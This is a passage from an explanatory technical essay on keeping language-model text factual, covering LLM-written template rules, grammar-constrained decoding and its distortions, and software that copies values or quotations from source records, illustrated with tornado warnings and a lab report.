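Warczyński and colleagues gave Llama 3 a set of facts and the matching sentence, and asked it to write a rule, a short piece of Python code that would produce the sentence and still work if the names changed. Software ran the code and accepted it if the output was within about five single-character edits of the original sentence. Otherwise the model got two chances to correct the code and then one fresh start. In just under seven hours this produced 3,408 rules, most only a few lines long. The model then invented sets of facts likely to occur together and wrote about 110,000 more rules for them, which hardly changed the quality scores.

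The finished program looks for a rule that matches the facts it receives. If none matches, it splits the facts into smaller groups and tries again. As a last resort, it prints the three parts of a fact in a row. This forces a case that no rule covers into a template, so a high-stakes system should return a refusal instead.

Lango and Dušek divided the work among several language models with separate roles and gave them no sentences to copy. A test writer invents examples until at least three tests cover each type of fact. An architect lists the functions the program needs, and a programmer writes them one at a time. Software runs the tests, and Llama 3.3 judges whether each output is correct. If any tests fail, an analyst decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new design. The cycle ends when every test passes or after a set number of rounds. For WebNLG, this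 produced 16 programs, one for each subject area. Programs built this way average 168 lines.

Experts in language generation then checked 75 texts from each method in the earlier experiment and 100 in the later one. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem and the time each method took to generate texts for the whole test set.

| | Rules by Llama 3 | Llama 3 writing freely | Programs by GPT-4.1 agents | Llama 3.3 writing freely |
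|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major unsupported statement | 13 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor error, such as a misspelt name | 4 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Omission | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Bad grammar or hard to read | 13 | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| Repetition | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Time | 3 seconds | 106 minutes | 7 seconds | 106 minutes |

The first row shows that rules don't always produce factual text. The rules written by Llama 3 produced major unsupported statements almost twice as often as the model did when writing freely, although the difference is only about five texts out of 75. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of the invented examples contained false statements, which the rules then reproduced, and that some rules were themselves faulty.

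The programs from the GPT-4.1 agents did much better, but they handled unfamiliar data poorly. On the WebNLG test set, the automatic judge rated 73 per cent of their texts grammatical, against 75 per cent for Llama 3.3 writing freely. On a separate set of true facts, the figures were 73 and 98 per cent. When names in those facts were swapped, they fell to 52 and 82 per cent. The judge was again Llama 3.3, which may rate its own style more highly. But some of the failures were clear faults in the agents' programs, which could not always handle dates in a new format.

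On OpenDialKG, a collection of facts from conversations, the program written by GPT-4.1 added unsupported facts to 1.3 per cent of texts and omitted something from 2.2 per cent. The figures for Llama 3.3 were 3.0 and 6.3 per cent. Programs written by models weaker than GPT-4.1 generally scored lower, so today's models would probably write better programs.

Both papers say that their systems may still produce non-factual text, and Lango and Dušek call for thorough testing before anyone uses one. The tests should include the organisation's own records. One language model wrote the agents' tests and another judged the results, and programs that had passed such tests still failed on a date format.

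### What rules cost now

Stoecklé says the drawback of RosaeNLG is having to write templates by hand for each use. That old objection is much weaker now that a model can draft thousands of rules in a working day, at least for short, tidy facts like those in WebNLG. Neither experiment included anything like a legal notice, where most of the work is deciding what the text must contain.

Small repairs are also quick. An experienced programmer corrected five faulty texts from the Llama 3 rules in three minutes each on average, and the automatic quality scores did not fall. Two software engineers corrected the omissions the experts had found in the GPT-4.1 programs, nearly always in under five minutes.

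How long inspection takes depends on the design. Reading the about 113,000 rules from the Llama 3 system at a minute per rule would take nearly 1,900 hours, about a working year. The 16 agent-written programs come to roughly 2,700 lines, which a programmer could read in a few days.

When rules take less work to write, templates for rare cases become worth writing, which can raise coverage. If one kind of warning comes up four times a year, a model can draft a template for it in minutes. A forecaster still has to approve the wording, and someone has to test the template alongside all the existing rules.

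## Constrained decoding: what it guarantees and what it does not

Constrained decoding allows a language model more varied wording than a template does, but the grammar guarantees only the form of the text. A warning can fit the grammar and still give the wrong end time.

### One token at a time

Suppose a model has written "Central Walthall County, until 6:45 a.m.:" and the grammar allows two sentences to follow, "Radar indicates a possible tornado" and "A tornado is on the ground". If each word is one token, the next step goes like this:

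1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Say "Radar" gets 0.50, "A" gets 0.10 and all the others share 0.40.
2. A checker sets a token's probability to zero if no permitted text can follow from it. Only "Radar" and "A" remain.
3. The software divides these two probabilities by their total, 0.60, so that they add up to 1 again. "Radar" rises to 0.83 and "A" to 0.17.
4. The software picks one of the two tokens and adds it to the text.

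If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

q(v) = p(v)/Z if the checker allows v, and 0 if it does not

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The special end token goes through the same check, so the model cannot end a text halfway through a sentence.

The checker does not use the source record. The record for this warning contains "radar indicated", but the checker still allows "A", and about one text in six would report a tornado on the ground.

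### Sound and complete checkers

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) defines two properties that a checker needs. A checker is sound if every token it allows leaves at least one way to finish a permitted text, and complete if it allows every token that does. Neither property is much use alone, because a checker can be sound by blocking every token or complete by blocking none.

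An unsound checker might let a warning finish without its end time. An incomplete one might block "Radar" by mistake, and then every warning would report a tornado on the ground. Incompleteness is harder to notice because every warning still fits the grammar.

### Why fast checkers have had bugs

A model's tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar. In JSON, a common format for structured data, the word "true" is a single symbol. A model may produce it as one token or as "tru" followed by "e", so the checker has to keep track of half-written symbols. A token may also contain two symbols, such as a closing brace and a closing bracket.

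The checker also has to keep track of the earlier text. Bhat and colleagues use a small grammar for sums such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3. The checker must allow a closing bracket after "(1" but block one after "1", where there is no open bracket to close.

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each one from scratch would take seconds at every step. Fast checkers therefore do most of the computation before generation starts. GreatGramma, the checker presented in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025), first builds a table. For each token and each state of a half-written symbol, the table lists the sequences of symbols that could result. During generation, the checker compares these sequences with its current position in the grammar.

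Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using constrained decoding. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that, for JSON and three programming languages, generation with its checker is almost as fast as generation without checking.

But the shortcuts are easy to get wrong. According to Bhat and colleagues, the GreatGramma paper found that some earlier checkers produced texts outside the grammar and others blocked tokens they should have allowed. Some never finished their preparation, even for simple grammars. XGrammar, a widely used checker, failed to compile one of the test grammars and crashed or looped forever on others. Its current version may do better.

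### A checker with a machine-checked proof

Bhat and colleagues rebuilt GreatGramma's checker in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their paper was accepted in November 2026 and will be presented at a conference in January 2027. As far as they know, theirs is the first complete computer-verified proof for constrained decoding.

The theorem covers any partial text that can still be finished within the grammar. The checker is sound and complete because it allows a token exactly when the text can still be finished within the grammar after that token, and it allows the end token exactly when the text is already a full text in the grammar.

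The main difficulty is that a text can usually continue in infinitely many ways. The proof shows that it is enough to check the symbols a token completes, plus one more, because a space or a new line can always separate anything after that from what came before.

The work exposed a bug in the published algorithm, which two of the four authors had helped to design. The bug appears with a symbol that can be "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. The checker starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when it reads "a", and returns to state 0 when it reads "b". Only state 1 marks a finished symbol. To allow an empty text, the published version also accepted the end token in state 0. But the checker is back in state 0 after "ab", so the text could end there with the symbol unfinished. If "a" stood for a county and "b" for a comma, a list could stop after "Walthall," with the next county missing. The corrected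 version has a separate starting state, so the checker can distinguish an empty text from an unfinished symbol.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every single character is also a token, and no token is empty.
- No grammar symbol is empty.
- Neither part of the checker, the one that groups characters into symbols or the one that reads the symbols, has dead ends.
- Some whitespace character, such as a new line, always ends the symbol before it and never affects whether a text is permitted.

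The whitespace assumption is the most restrictive and may fail for formats such as Python and YAML, where spacing affects meaning. Bhat and colleagues prove that all the assumptions hold for a simple form of JSON, with a newline as the separator. A grammar for warnings could also satisfy them by treating each approved sentence as one symbol. The checker would then allow any number of blank lines between sentences, which could be a nuisance on a phone screen.

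### What the proof leaves out

The proof applies to the Lean version of the checker, in which one search takes exponential time because the code was written for clarity rather than speed. An organisation that uses a different checker has only that checker's tests to rely on. The proof also starts from finished components for reading characters and symbols, and does not show that they match the written grammar.

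The grammar may be wrong. If it allows "Take shelter now" after a cancelled warning, even a perfect checker will allow it. A grammar that lacks a needed option can do more harm. If the agency added a third threat level, a rule-based system could refuse to write, but a constrained model would have to choose one of the two existing threat sentences, because the checker blocks everything else. The grammar should therefore include a fixed refusal that starts the fallback, although this doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it when it should.

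Soundness also does not guarantee that a text will finish within the length limit, because a permitted ending may need more tokens than remain. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, had a model convert 1,132 English sentences into graphs of their meaning. The limit was 68 tokens, enough for about 90 per cent of the correct graphs. With token blocking alone, 74 graphs reached the limit before they were complete.

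At every step, Zhang's remedy keeps ready a complete ending that fits in the remaining space. The software chooses a token that departs from this ending only if it has found another such ending that follows from that token. With this remedy, every graph was complete. A simpler remedy, which reserved the last 16 tokens for an ending, put placeholders into 162 of the graphs. In a warning, a complete text with a made-up ending could be worse than one that visibly breaks off, so a text that runs out of space should normally go to the fallback.

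### Valid form, wrong content

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters each did 14 tasks that required JSON output, such as extracting data from a receipt or preparing an email for software to send. They did every task first without constrained decoding, then with each of two tools that apply it, Outlines and XGrammar.

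| Model | Valid structure, no blocking | Valid structure, either checker | Content score, no blocking | Content score, Outlines | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
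| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Blocking removed every structural failure and improved most content scores. On the receipt task, for example, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the structure required a number. Once the checker blocked the quotation mark, they wrote the right number.

Other errors remained. One task required two actions, a web search and an email, but the smallest model produced only the search, with or without blocking. The output was valid because the structure required at least one action. On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B produced both actions under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the score measured only whether the required parts were present.

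With 14 tasks per model, one failure changes the validity rate by seven points, so the exact percentages matter little.

A larger test found a similar gap in frontier models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models an input containing a source text, a question and a required JSON structure. GPT-5.4 followed the structure in 99.3 per cent of cases, but only 79.8 per cent of its values exactly matched the answer key, and 46.9 per cent of its answers were entirely correct. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0 per cent of values right on ordinary text, 67.2 per cent on text from scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on meeting transcripts. In one example, the output was valid JSON but said "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

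These figures probably overstate the errors. The scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the key had "American", and it gave no credit for correct items in the wrong order. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, and newer models may do better. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), published a month earlier, reports substantial errors in the keys of every public benchmark of this kind it reviewed. Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent of their text records contained errors, and corrected the ones they found. Even together, these factors probably don't explain the whole gap between 99 and 80 per cent.

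A grammar can require the tornado warning to include an end time in the right format. It cannot ensure that the time is correct, for example 5:45 rather than 6:45, unless someone builds a separate grammar for each warning that contains only that warning's facts.

### How blocking distorts the model's choices

Token blocking can also make an error more likely. Suppose a model is about to state the threat in a warning, and it gives the opening "A" a probability of 0.9 and "Radar" 0.1. After "A", the model nearly always continues with "tornado warning is in effect", which the grammar does not allow. The only ending the grammar allows there, "tornado is on the ground", has a probability of 0.01. After "Radar", the allowed ending has a probability of 0.9.

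| Opening | Probability of opening | Probability of permitted ending | Probability of whole sentence | Share with token blocking | Share of the model's own permitted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| "Radar" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

At the first step, both openings can still lead to a permitted text, so the checker does not change their probabilities. After "A", it blocks everything except the report of a tornado on the ground. Nine in ten warnings would contain that report, though the model without the checker would write it less than once in a hundred times. If the software always chose the most likely token, every warning would contain it.

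The last column shows the result of letting the model write freely and keeping only the permitted texts. These texts make up 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099 of its output, and "Radar" accounts for 0.09/0.099, or about 91 per cent, of them.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends their analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens and then verifying them. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 17 permitted five-digit strings, all equally likely. One begins with 0 and the other 16 begin with 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first digit, blocking invalid tokens produces the string that begins with 0 half the time, instead of 1 time in 17.

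The distortion depends on how much the openings differ in their chance of reaching a permitted ending. If "A" and "Radar" had the same chance, blocking would not change their relative probabilities. It therefore helps to use a model that already tends to write in the required form, and to describe that form in the prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left out blocking combined with a prompt that did not mention the format, because the output was incoherent.

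### Correcting the distortion

An exact correction exists. Let h be the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, will end with a permitted text. A theorem in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the corrected probability of token v as

p(v) × h(after v) / h(before v)

For "A" this is 0.9 × 0.01/0.099, or about 9 per cent, which matches the last column of the table. But calculating h requires summing over every possible continuation, which is usually impossible. Practical methods either estimate h or avoid calculating it.

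Rejection sampling is the simplest way around this problem. The model writes freely, and software discards any text that does not fit the grammar and tries again. The accepted texts occur in the same proportions to one another as in free generation. In the example this takes about ten attempts on average, but if only one text in a million fitted, it would take about a million, which is impractical.

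Park, Wang and colleagues proposed a faster method, ASAp. It starts as ordinary token blocking but records every failed attempt and subtracts its probability from later ones. Each attempt that begins "A tornado warning" makes "A" a little less likely, until the proportions are right. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can remove an error only after encountering it, so it is slow when there are many different errors. Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, say that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. They propose Markov chain Monte Carlo instead, a family of methods that repeatedly make random changes to a sample and accept or reject each one, so that the samples gradually approach the right proportions.

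Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance. For each grammar, the model writes 1,000 texts freely and software records which ones fit. A much smaller model then learns to predict success from the checker's current state and the next token. On grammars for database queries and for a type of logical formula, the output distribution was on average four to five times closer to the right one than with token blocking, by a standard measure. The method took at most 1.25 times as long as blocking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

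Retraining can also make a model more likely to choose permitted wording in the first place. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with a model that would otherwise write "great success" or "huge success". The grammar allows neither "great" nor "huge", so the software picks "real", and the text becomes "real disaster". The paper's training method rewards an output if the original model gives it a high probability and if the input can be reconstructed from it. This raised scores by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks, compared with token blocking that always picked the most likely permitted token. Once the model is trained, generation takes no more computation than before.

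All of these methods except retraining are meant to restore the model's original relative probabilities for the permitted texts. If the model gives the wrong threat level a higher probability than the right one, an exact correction will reproduce that error.

### Whether format limits harm reasoning

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models answered reasoning questions less accurately when they had to answer in a fixed format, and many researchers blamed token blocking. One possible explanation is that the format takes up space the model needs to work through the problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this matters most for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may need to write down intermediate steps. It warns that the output can fit the schema even when the answer is wrong.

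Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens. Six freely downloadable models averaged 61.5 per cent on mathematics, science and logic questions when they could answer in any format. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered the average score to 57.3 per cent, and adding token blocking lowered it to 55.7 per cent, so most of the loss came from the format request. Blocking also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent.

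Asking five models to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, also lowered their writing scores by about 5 to 16 points out of 100. Another language model judged the writing, but removing the markup beforehand made little difference, so the lower scores were probably not just a reaction to the markup.

Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to write in XML, another structured format, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON. A team should therefore test the exact model and format it plans to use.

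Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach a more favourable conclusion about blocking. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and format with and without blocking. Accuracy was the same or higher with blocking. The most reliable gains came from rules about the answer itself. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the checker allowed only answers of exactly four letters. One model's accuracy rose from 62.9 to 68.7 per cent.

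Both studies found that most of the harm comes from asking for a format. Their results for blocking may differ partly because they scored answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover an answer even from badly formatted output, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it. Blocking could raise scores more under the second, stricter rule.

Both also found that letting the model reason before the format applies helps. Lee and colleagues had a model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Software can also let the model reason freely and enforce the format only when it reaches the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

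Blocking tokens that the grammar forbids provably cannot make a correct answer less likely, if the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. At each step, blocking divides the probability of the correct token by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is never more than 1.

This is compatible with the distortion in the tornado example, where the correct sentence begins with "Radar":

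| Output | No blocking | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and permitted | 9% | 10% |
| Wrong and permitted | 0.9% | 90% |
| Not permitted | 90.1% | 0% |

Blocking makes the correct sentence slightly more likely, as the proof requires. But it also turns nearly all of the 90.1 per cent of texts that the grammar does not allow into wrong warnings that pass a simple format check. Without blocking, the check would catch those texts and send them to the fallback. In the comparison formula, blocking removes the fallback cost but raises the error rate from 0.9 to 90 per cent.

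The software can at least record when this might be happening. Zhang proves that if the software always takes the most likely token, blocking changes nothing until the checker rejects the model's first choice. An organisation can log each of these rejections and send the texts with the most rejections to a person. In the tornado example, the log would show a rejection right after "A tornado", where the model's first choice was "warning".

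## Tying each fact in the text to its source

A model constrained by a grammar still generates every digit. In some hybrid systems, software instead copies the facts from the source record, and the model only selects among them or writes the words around them.

The lab record below is an invented example. All results are in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The lab has flagged the potassium as critical because a level that high can stop the heart.

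| Test | Yesterday | Today | Normal range | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 139 | 140 | 133–146 | None |
| Potassium | 7.0 | 6.8 | 3.5–5.3 | Critical |
| Urea | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.5–7.8 | None |

### Why software should do the copying

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Copying Is Hard* that language models often make mistakes when copying text. They gave models long documents and asked for particular passages word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three larger commercial models they tried, copied 56 per cent of contract clauses exactly. Three small open models copied between 6 and 19 per cent exactly. Some models copied past the end of the passage, some stopped early, and one changed "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of a security key.

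These scores probably understate how accurately the models copy, because a single wrong character counted as a failure and the models also had to find the right clause and put it into JSON. Extra training raised the small models' scores on contracts to between 90 and 99 per cent. But even with that training and a tool that controls when copying starts and stops, about one passage in 20 was wrong across the four kinds of text in the test.

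A model may also change a value that looks wrong. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received an altered drug dose and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. A program that looks up the dose by its field name copies the stored value unchanged.

### Choosing among approved templates

The narrowest job for a model is to pick one of several templates that people have approved. For the lab record there might be three:

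- A: All results are within the normal range.
- B: [Test] is critically high at [value] mmol/L. Call the ward doctor now.
- C: [Test] is slightly outside the normal range at [value] mmol/L. Repeat the test.

The model reads the record and returns one letter. Constrained decoding can limit its answer to A, B, C or a refusal. Software then fills the slots, and the reader sees nothing that the model wrote.

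If the model picks A when a result is out of range, the text is fluent and approved but dangerously wrong. The software should therefore test a condition before it prints each template, which for A is that every result is within its range. But if exactly one template's condition holds, a rule could have made the choice without the model. A model is useful when the choice depends on information that is hard to extract with rules, such as a doctor's note about whether the patient is on dialysis. The software can then check the template against the lab results, but it can't check whether the model interpreted the note correctly.

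*EpiGuard* (2026), an early-warning system for infectious diseases, has similar checks. One accepts only four risk levels, from "OK" to "CRITICAL". Another compares the report with the amount of evidence and the analysis behind it. The system also keeps separate templates for absent, sparse and abundant evidence, and the template for abundant evidence adds fields for the historical trend and the forecast. Separate templates are a useful precaution in themselves, because a report based on sparse evidence has no field for a forecast.

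### Placeholders that software fills

A model can write whole sentences without writing any of the values in them. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had models write placeholders that name fields in the source record. With the lab record, it works like this:

1. Software gives the model the record, with a name for each field.
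2. The model writes "Potassium is [potassium.today] mmol/L, above the normal range."
3. Software finds the field and replaces the placeholder with 6.8.
4. The display links 6.8 to its place in the record, so that a reader can check it.

If the model names a field that does not exist, the software prints "undefined". At least one placeholder failed this way in up to 4 per cent of texts, depending on the model and task. A high-stakes system should send any text with this error to the fallback.

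The model can also name a field that exists but is the wrong one, such as [urea.today] after the word "Potassium". The team checked the placeholders in 20 basketball reports and found that 99.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 99.5 per cent of GPT-4's were correct. At these rates, a text with ten placeholders has a 2 to 5 per cent chance of containing a wrong one, if the errors are independent. Newer models probably do better, but the method does not prevent the error.

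Sixty people looked for errors in basketball reports, some with links to the record and some without. Each planted error was a placeholder that named the wrong field, one whose value was close to the correct value. With links, people decided about 20 per cent faster and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors.

Placeholders made little difference when the same team had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists, some with altered facts, and then answer questions from the finished texts. The model answered 72 per cent correctly from texts written with placeholders and 69 per cent from ordinary texts. When the prompt included two examples, both figures were 79 per cent. Placeholders might be expected to help most with altered facts, which contradict what the model learned in training. One possible reason for the small difference is that the texts with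 placeholders left slightly more out.

A model can also type a number instead of using a placeholder. A grammar that forbids digits outside placeholders prevents this, although the model could still express a quantity in words, such as "doubled".

In Solatorio's method, by contrast, the model writes the number itself and attaches a tag that names an entry in the source data. Before the text appears on screen, software compares the number with the entry and adds a "verified" mark only if they match. Solatorio proves that a number never gets the mark if its tag is missing or invalid, or if the comparison fails. The model cannot produce the mark by writing "verified", because separate software adds it.

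The organisation chooses the rule for what counts as a match. One of the rules rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, a potassium result of 5.4, which is above the normal range, could appear as 4.7, which is inside it, and still get the mark, because both round to 5. Solatorio suggests that data providers may require exact equality for drug doses.

The mark also covers only the number. If the model writes "Potassium is 4.6 mmol/L" but tags the number as today's urea, the mark will still appear. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a way to prevent this in statistical reports. Before the model writes anything, other software fixes the source, numbers, direction and permitted strength of each claim. That software also prints the claims, and the model writes only short paragraphs linking them. For the lab record, "potassium, down from 7.0 to 6.8, critical"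 would be one unit that the model could not split. But the model could still add that the results are reassuring overall.

Fixing the facts in advance seems to help much less with that kind of error. Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing factualness and controllability of Data-to-Text Generation via data views and constraints*, compared basketball reports written with and without a plan of the content. The plan greatly reduced wrong names and numbers and somewhat reduced wrong words, but it made no difference to context errors, where the wording leads readers to a false conclusion. The models were of an older type, but a newer model given the same plan would still have to choose the wording.

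### Quoting without rewriting

When the facts are in a document, software can copy whole passages. mattyyeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes how a team at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, does this:

1. Software splits the documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference.
2. It finds passages that are relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model, with their references.
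3. The model writes an answer and puts a reference on each quotation.
4. Software throws away the model's version of the quotation, looks up the reference and shows the original passage in a blue box. If the reference does not exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

The text in the blue box is always quoted word for word because it never passes through the model. But the model may choose an irrelevant passage, and its own comments outside the box may be false. In a small test with 60 questions, the hallucination rate outside the box was 2 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a similar system without the boxes. The quoted material was relevant in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent, a difference of about one answer.

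In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) removed the comments as well. They numbered the lines of hospital guidelines and had the model return only the numbers of the lines that answered a question. Software then printed those lines. The same method would work on the lab record. The model would return "2" and the software would print the whole potassium row, with its range and flag, so the model could not put the potassium value next to the wrong test.

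Three clinicians from the team rated the answers to 96 questions about acute care. Four answers were irrelevant, and none had a major omission. About 8 per cent had a minor omission, and 29 per cent contained something unnecessary. The team also tried prompting the same model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences. The answers were less than half as long, but 17 per cent had a major omission, which can happen even when every sentence comes from the source. One answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, left out the follow-up with a cardiologist and the drug that protects the stomach during treatment.

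Selecting lines works less well in long documents. In national guidelines averaging about 5,200 words, GPT-5-mini selected 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. A doctor in a hurry could easily miss the important line. The system also chooses one guideline before it chooses any lines, so a mistake at that step produces accurate quotations from the wrong document. A line can also lose its meaning without its heading, for example if a dose for adults appears without the word "Adults".

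Quotations can also give false support to a claim. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models follow each claim with a quotation, and used constrained decoding to allow only text from the cited document. They scored the citations from 0 to 100 against sources that annotators had marked as correct:

| Qwen3-8B, exact quotation enforced | Right document | Right passage |
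|---|---|---|
| General questions | 75 | 55 |
| Questions from 32 fields | 66 | 27 |
| Biomedical questions | 43 | 17 |

The model found the right document more often than the right passage. With another model, Gemma 3 12B, enforcing exact quotation lowered the passage score on biomedical questions from 29 to 21. Both models are small, and a good passage that the annotators had not marked would score badly, so the figures may understate how well current systems perform. But they show that a model can easily quote the wrong passage exactly.

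### A grammar for one record

Constrained decoding can control facts as well as form if software builds a new grammar for each record, with that record's names and numbers as the only options. A single grammar for all records cannot do this because, as *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) explains, a grammar fixed in advance cannot require the output to reproduce the input. In the textbook example, no context-free grammar (a common kind in constrained decoding) can describe the set of texts that consist of the same string twice.

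Here is such a grammar for the lab record. An arrow means "can be", and a vertical bar means "or".

```
report   → sentence | sentence report
sentence → test " is " number " mmol/L. "
         | test " has fallen from " number " to " number " mmol/L. "
test     → "Sodium" | "Potassium" | "Urea"
number   → "139" | "140" | "7.0" | "6.8" | "4.9" | "4.6"
```

This grammar blocks "Potassium is 5.8 mmol/L", because 5.8 is not in the record. But it allows all of these:

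| Permitted text | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Potassium is 4.6 mmol/L. | The number belongs to urea. It would be a normal result for potassium, so it hides the emergency. |
| Potassium has fallen from 7.0 to 6.8 mmol/L. | This is true but misleading. It sounds like a recovery, and the level is still critical. |
| Sodium is 140 mmol/L. Urea is 4.6 mmol/L. | Both sentences are true, but the critical result is missing. |

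The grammar allows 126 different sentences, 18 of the first form and 108 of the second. If "is" refers to today's result, only five of them are true.

A stricter grammar ties each number to its test and puts the critical result first:

```
report → "Potassium is 6.8 mmol/L, critically high. " others
others → nothing | sodium | urea | sodium urea | urea sodium
sodium → "Sodium is 140 mmol/L, normal. "
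urea   → "Urea is 4.6 mmol/L, normal. "
```

The grammar allows only five reports, all of them true and all including the potassium. But the model now decides only whether to mention sodium and urea, and in which order, which a simple rule could do just as well. The program that builds the grammar also becomes critical, because if it reads the wrong row, the model cannot write the right value.

### Rephrasing a finished text

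In the reverse arrangement, rules produce a complete text and a model makes it more fluent. Reiter's *Using language models to improve rule/template NLG* gives an example from a 2020 paper by Kale and Rastogi, in which a template describes a flight in four stiff sentences. The model's version opens with "How about an American Airlines flight that leaves at 2:40 pm?", followed by the facts that the flight is direct and costs $78.

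Software can check that the text still contains the airline, the time, the price and the word "direct". This text passes, but the model has dropped the word "onward", so the reader no longer learns which leg of the journey this is. The omission hardly matters here, but the check would not detect it even if it did.

The advantage of this hybrid is that if the check finds a problem, the software can print the template's text, which is complete and already approved. In the comparison formula, the penalty for falling back is then close to zero, so the check can reject any doubtful rewrite.

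Even a strict check covers only what is on its list. Suppose the template says potassium is "critically high" and the model changes it to "slightly high". The name and number are still correct, so a check of only those two would pass. The team could add "critically high" to the list of required phrases, but "no longer critically high" would also pass. A second model could compare the meaning of the two texts, though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

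Reiter warns that a model may introduce hallucinations and omissions if it rewrites too freely, and suggests starting with simple changes. Correcting "a apple" to "an apple" is a low-risk use. Rewriting a three-sentence lab report is harder to justify, since the doctor gains very little from smoother prose.

### Adding rules about meaning

The first lab grammar allowed "Potassium is 4.6" because it treated the name and the number as separate choices. An attribute grammar can connect them by attaching values to parts of a text and adding rules for combining those values. In programming, for example, the rules can classify 5 + 2.3 as a decimal number and 5 + 2.3 + "oops" as invalid, even though both have the allowed form "something plus something".

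*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules while a model is writing code. At each step, software turns the unfinished program into a logic problem, with gaps for the parts not yet written. A program called a solver then checks whether there is any safe way to finish. If there is none, the software blocks the token.

They tested this on 77 functions that CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, wrote in the programming language C. The rules covered three errors: following a pointer that may not point to anything, dividing by a number that may be zero, and using a variable before it has a value. In one function, the software let the model read from a list because an earlier line had checked that the list existed. When the researchers removed that line, the software blocked the read.

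The software made about 11,800 checks at three temperature settings:

| Result of check | Share of checks | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No safe way to finish | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 seconds |
| A safe way exists | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| No answer within the time limit | 22–25% | 5 seconds |

When a check ran out of time, the software allowed the token and relied on a later check of the whole program so far. If that later check failed, the software could not go back and repair the code. A stricter setting would block every token the solver could not decide on, which keeps the guarantee but also blocks some safe code. The proof that the method is sound and complete assumes a solver that always finds an answer. The results also do not include how many of the 77 functions were safe in the end, or how many worked as intended.

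Some of this would carry over to lab reports. A team could write rules such as these:

- After the name of a test, only that test's results may appear.
- "Has fallen" may appear only if yesterday's result was higher than today's.
- The text may not end until it has given every critical result.

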